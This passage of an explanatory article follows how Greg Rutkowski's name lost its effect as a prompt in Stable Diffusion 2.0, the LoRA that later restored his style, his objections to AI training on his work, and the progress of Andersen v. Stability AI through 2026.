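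A new encoder could have this effect even if all his pictures stayed in the training data. The image model receives only the encoder's numbers for a name, not the name. If the numbers for his name are much like those for any other unfamiliar name, the model has little to connect with his style. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* concluded that the artworks were still in the training data but the encoder could no longer link them to the names. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) also blamed the new encoder for the failure of the "Greg Rutkowski" trick.

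Mostaque exaggerated when he wrote that LAION did not have artists, since Exhibit A lists eight pictures by Rutkowski alone. The lawyers believe that OpenCLIP learned from them too, because LAION trained it on the part of LAION-5B with English captions. The captions may help to explain why this wasn't enough. If they mostly used "Grzegorz Rutkowski" and "88grzes", the encoder would have had fewer examples linking "Greg Rutkowski" to his paintings. This is a guess, but it could be tested by giving version 2.0 the same prompt with each form of his name.

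The encoder may not have been the only cause. The adult-content filter was so strict that it removed many harmless pictures, especially of people. Two weeks later, Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 and trained the model further. The company promised in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the update "brings back many of the old prompts" and handles art styles much better. Version 2.1 still used OpenCLIP, so some of the lost styles must have depended on the training data or the amount of training. The announcement doesn't mention Rutkowski, and it is unclear whether the filter removed any of his pictures.

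It's also unclear whether Stability AI welcomed the loss of artists' styles. When The Verge asked Mostaque whether the company made the changes to avoid legal trouble, he didn't answer. According to The Decoder, he hoped that using LAION's data would give the company more control, and it might later let artists opt out. He had an obvious interest in how people understood the change, but the company's technical description supports his account. On this evidence, it's more likely that the model stopped linking Rutkowski's name to his style than that the company deliberately removed his pictures.

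Joseph Saveri Law Firm wrote in the complaint that Rutkowski "was also removed as a possible prompt", but cited only the Decrypt article. The firm gave much better evidence for three other artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, whose names produced an error message in DreamStudio, Stability AI's online service, after they sued. It reported no such message for Rutkowski.

OpenAI later used an explicit rule against artists' names in its image generator DALL-E 3. Willison (2023) published instructions for the system to refuse the style of any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, and to replace the name with three adjectives, an art movement or period, and the main medium. Such a rule would exclude Rutkowski however well the model had learned his style. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, users could still type his name, but it had little effect.

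### The LoRA

Mostaque had told users who missed the artists that they would need to "fine-tune" them back in, meaning train the model further on pictures of their choice. In 2023, a developer called Lykon did this for Rutkowski with a LoRA, a small add-on file that lets an existing model produce a new subject or style without changing the model itself. Lykon shared the file on Civitai, a site where people exchange image models.

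A LoRA needs very few pictures. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) trained LoRAs on sets of 15 images and on sets of only three. Each LoRA had a random code word, so the base model didn't need to know the artist's name. When prompted with the software-written captions from their training, the LoRAs trained on three images could even produce memorized versions of the originals.

Lykon wrote on Civitai that Rutkowski's name had been one of the most used in prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was now "mostly gone", so making a LoRA seemed "a good idea". Lykon added that the result wasn't perfect but was "close enough" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*).

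By then Rutkowski had publicly objected to this use of his work. Lykon offered to remove the LoRA if he asked, but argued that "an accurate immortal depiction of his style is in everyone's best interest". Rutkowski would first have had to find the file. Removing it would not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded or, as Harrison Dupré pointed out, stopped anyone from making another.

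## His objections, the lawsuit and his painting since 2022

When Rutkowski's name caught on as a prompt in 2022, he was surprised but at first thought it might be a good way to reach new audiences, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it*. Then he searched for his name online to see whether a piece he had worked on was out yet, and found pictures that had his name attached but were not his.

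About a month after Stable Diffusion's release, Rutkowski wondered what would happen in a year. He feared that AI art would flood the internet until he couldn't find his own work there. That could lose a freelancer work, because an art director who looked him up and found a malformed AI image might well hire somebody else.

He sounded more worried in 2023, when he told Creative Bloq that he had responded by shouting "what the hell!" and then reading a lot about the subject. He said he was "shocked and anxious" because anyone could make a picture in five seconds using an artist's name as a guide to style. He expected this to affect many other artists and found it hard to see what future they had.

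### What he objects to

Rutkowski told Hyperallergic that image generators used artists' names to steer the style "without asking anyone for permission" to use their works. This objection covers both training on his pictures and using his name in prompts. A company can limit one without limiting the other, as probably happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

He also objects to false attribution. According to Creative Bloq, some people signed AI-generated pictures as Rutkowski, which confused his fans and people in the industry. This would be a problem even if he had agreed to AI training on his work. Fantasy art collectors rely on the signature, and a bad picture with his name on it can damage his reputation.

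His fear of losing work is harder to check. He called AI art "a threat to our careers", but in these interviews he didn't name a commission he had lost. Neverwinter expansions with his key art were still coming out in 2023, and he told Creative Bloq he was busy with new projects. A well-known painter with loyal clients is probably among the last to lose work, so his case is weak evidence about beginners. Chris Colman of the studio Final Frontier had also talked to Creative Bloq about using generated pictures for mood boards, the collections of images that set a project's look. The studio then brought in artists to develop the concepts and paint the final pictures.

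Rutkowski's broadest complaint is about unregulated data collection, which he thinks could lead to forgery and fraud. His example was Lapine, a Californian artist who discovered that LAION-5B included private photographs from her medical records, taken by her doctor in 2013. LAION only collected links, so someone else must have put the photographs online first. The case shows that automatic collection can pick up very private material, but not that anyone used it for fraud. The falsely signed paintings are closer to the forgeries he had in mind.

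### What he wants and how Stability AI replied

Rutkowski told Creative Bloq that the technology was "an inevitable thing", and he doesn't blame the people who type his name into prompts, since for them "it's a cool experiment". He wants regulation to protect artists but hasn't said what the rules should be.

Rutkowski told Creative Bloq that, in an ideal world, the developers of generators like Stable Diffusion would reset their commercial datasets and remove artists' work. The complaint by Joseph Saveri Law Firm quotes a passage in which LAION's researchers recommended using LAION-5B, in its current form, only for academic research. But removing a picture from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. Stability AI would have to train a new model, and people would still have their copies of the old one. Rutkowski seemed to recognize this when he said that "an AI never forgets".

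Stability AI replied mainly through Tom Mason, its chief technology officer, who told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that there were "open questions and differing legal opinions" and that he expected people to settle them over time. He pointed out that Stable Diffusion's license forbids using the model to break the law. He advised artists who wanted their work out of the dataset to contact LAION, which he described as independent of Stability AI.

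None of this deals with consent. The license governs how people use the finished model, not how the developers got the pictures. Contacting LAION leaves the work to the artist, who must first find the pictures. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband's art career, had contacted Stability AI directly and said the company did not acknowledge or answer her request.

LAION's independence is also open to question. The lawyers quote Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, as writing in August 2022, "I funded LAION". After the artists sued, he denied that the company had funded LAION. In December 2022, he had said that future versions of Stable Diffusion would use "fully licensed" images. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked at a Senate hearing in July 2023 whether Stability AI paid for its training data, its representative, Ben Brooks, replied, "There is no arrangement in place."

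### Fair use and style

Fair use is a stronger defense for the companies. This rule in US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt relied on this defense in October 2026 in a separate suit over about 104,000 car photographs, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

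Some of these considerations favor Rutkowski, because his pictures are imaginative works and developers copied them whole for products that make money. The usual counterargument is that training extracts general patterns for a new purpose and that the model doesn't republish the pictures. MIT Technology Review mentioned Google's victory over authors who objected to its copying their books for Google Books. But Google Books helps people find existing books, whereas an image generator makes new pictures that can compete with the ones it was trained on.

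His fear of losing work also matters legally. If a game studio types his name into an image generator instead of hiring him, he loses a fee. The fair use defense could depend on whether a judge counts that loss as harm to the market for his paintings, or counts only pictures that replace a particular painting.

Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that training on images scraped without consent could infringe copyright in the UK, where Stability AI is based. The British copyright exception covered only noncommercial use, but Stability AI was selling access to its model through DreamStudio.

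Copyright also doesn't protect a style by itself. Anyone may paint a huge dragon half hidden in smoke, with thick brushstrokes and a tiny rider below, but copying the particular arrangement of "Dragon's Breath" could infringe copyright. Painters depend on this rule too. Rutkowski could draw on Frank Frazetta and Boris Vallejo for Neverwinter without asking either of them.

The rule is a good defense for a generated picture that merely resembles his work. In the car-photo case, the companies likewise argue that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look". The rule is a much weaker defense for training, because developers had to download complete pictures to train their models.

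### Andersen v. Stability AI

Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed the suit in federal court in San Francisco in January 2023. They sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, the site Rutkowski had once called his main gallery. In October, Judge William Orrick dismissed everything except the claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying pictures for training, but he let the artists revise the rest.

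Rutkowski and six other artists joined the lawsuit with the amended complaint of 29 November 2023, which also added Runway, a company that had worked on Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. Stability AI and DeviantArt objected to the new plaintiffs. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Orrick agreed that the original plaintiffs should have asked permission to add them, but he let them stay because he would have given permission anyway.

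The lawyers allege that the companies trained their models on Rutkowski's pictures, including the eight they had found in LAION-5B. Their allegations about the use of his name concern Midjourney, which originally advised users in its online tips to "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style" and listed "Greg Rutkowski" among them. It also suggested the prompt "A temple by Greg Rutkowski and Ross Tran". The lawyers say Midjourney deleted the pages two weeks after the first complaint. They also say that it published sample prompts with his name in its printed magazine, and that its chief executive, David Holz, posted a link to a list of more than 4,700 artists' names.

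They base two claims on this under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law. The first, false endorsement, is that Midjourney made people likely to think the artists approved of its product. The second concerns trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognize who made a product. The lawyers describe Rutkowski's trade dress as "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style".

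On 12 August 2024, Orrick ruled on which claims could go forward. The table shows the result for each claim and whether the claim, as the lawyers wrote it in 2023, covered Rutkowski.

| Claim | Defendants | Result | Did it cover Rutkowski? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | All four | Survived | Unclear; the lawyers listed no registered works for him |
| Inducing others to infringe copyright | Stability AI, Runway | Survived | Unclear, for the same reason |
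| False endorsement and trade dress | Midjourney | Survived | Yes, by name |
| Removing signatures, captions and other copyright information | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | Failed | Yes |
| Unjust enrichment | All four | Failed, but the artists could revise it | Yes |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | Failed | Probably, as a member of the site |

At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. Orrick therefore did not find that anyone had infringed Rutkowski's copyright or misused his name.

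The claim about inducing infringement relied partly on Mostaque's boast that Stability AI had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. The company replied that one remark didn't prove it intended to encourage copying, and that Stable Diffusion had many lawful uses. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about video recorders in 1984. Orrick considered this case different because the artists allege that Stable Diffusion was built largely on copyrighted works and necessarily uses them when it runs. He postponed deciding whether copying was a glitch, as Stability AI contended, or part of the design.

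Mostaque's description can't be literally true of every picture. If the model learned from 600 million images, two gigabytes would leave about three bytes for each, roughly enough for three letters of text. The model could still have memorized some of them, and the lawyers cited research in which image generators reproduced training pictures.

The claim about removing copyright information failed because the artists had not shown generated pictures identical to their originals, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage. Midjourney argued that it had made no false statement about the artists and that their descriptions of trade dress were too broad. Orrick left both arguments to be decided later.

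Rutkowski's false endorsement claim looks stronger than his trade dress claim, because Midjourney recommended his name in its own instructions. His lawyers still have to show that readers would think he had approved this use of his name. For the trade dress claim, buyers would have to recognize the look as his in particular, but "lavish fantasy scenes" in a classical style would describe the work of many Dungeons & Dragons illustrators.

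The lawyers brought the copyright claims for artists with registered works. In 2023 they listed registrations for seven of the ten artists, but not for Rutkowski, McKernan or Hawke Southworth. This doesn't necessarily exclude Rutkowski, because US law doesn't require registration before a suit over most foreign works. But it could limit his compensation, because an artist generally needs a timely registration to get statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss.

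The artists also want to bring a class action on behalf of many others. Five of the six classes they proposed in 2023 included only people or companies with US nationality or residence, which left out Rutkowski, who lives in Poland. The sixth, for artists on Midjourney's list of names, had no such limit. A plaintiff can pursue his own claims without belonging to a class.

### The case since 2024

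The artists filed another amended complaint on 31 October 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. By January 2026, McKernan and Southworth were no longer plaintiffs, but Rutkowski and seven others were, according to lawyers for both sides in Saveri, Botwinick and colleagues' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026).

Midjourney had recently sent a written question to Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye. These were the same five artists whose trade dress the lawyers had described in 2023, which suggests that Rutkowski's claims over his name and style were still active.

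The eight artists had handed over more than 24,600 documents. Runway had supplied more than 60 terabytes of data from LAION-5B, and Stability AI about 100 terabytes of training data. The artists' lawyers complained that Stability AI's data came in more than 260,000 pieces with no guide to how they fitted together. If the lawyers can sort out the data, they may be able to show which models Stability AI trained on Rutkowski's pictures.

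The artists want damages and the destruction of any copies the companies made or used unlawfully. The second demand is similar to Rutkowski's wish for datasets that exclude artists' work. The companies deny that they owe anything and oppose a class action, arguing that the artists' circumstances differ too much.

In February 2026 the artists filed a third amended complaint, with more proposed classes and a wider range of datasets, according to MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026). Orrick moved the next major hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, mostly as the artists had asked. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) remarked that this was the first copyright suit against generative AI companies but had moved more slowly than later ones. The artists' lawyers had said in January they were struggling to find a qualified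 machine learning expert willing to testify. The companies blamed them for the slow progress.

Orrick has since postponed the hearing again, to 29 September 2027. He granted the artists' request over Stability AI's opposition and wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances," according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. The January schedule set a jury trial for 5 April 2027, but the case now has no trial date.

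At the hearing, Orrick will consider whether the artists can represent a class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial because the important facts aren't in dispute. If he accepts the fair use defense, the copyright claims could end at that stage. Rutkowski's claims against Midjourney over his name and style come under trademark law, so that ruling would not automatically end them.

### Large canvases

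In June 2026, Creative Bloq covered Rutkowski's traditional fine art, epic fantasy scenes on large canvases. The subjects are familiar from his game work.

Returning to traditional painting was already Rutkowski's main goal in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion's release, so it does not appear to have been a retreat from AI. He told Displate that month that he hoped to make a personal series of oil paintings and hold a few exhibitions, perhaps including one that combined traditional and digital work. He also said he would keep painting digitally.

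AI may have strengthened Rutkowski's interest in handmade things. He told Creative Bloq in 2023 that he appreciated them more than before, and that he didn't think anyone really wanted to own an AI-generated print.

Working in oils won't keep Rutkowski's pictures out of training data if he posts photographs of them online. Gregory Manchess, another plaintiff, is known for his oil paintings, and LAION-5B includes his work. In the lawyers' "chef" test, adding Manchess's name to the prompt produced chefs in what the lawyers described as his characteristic brushwork.
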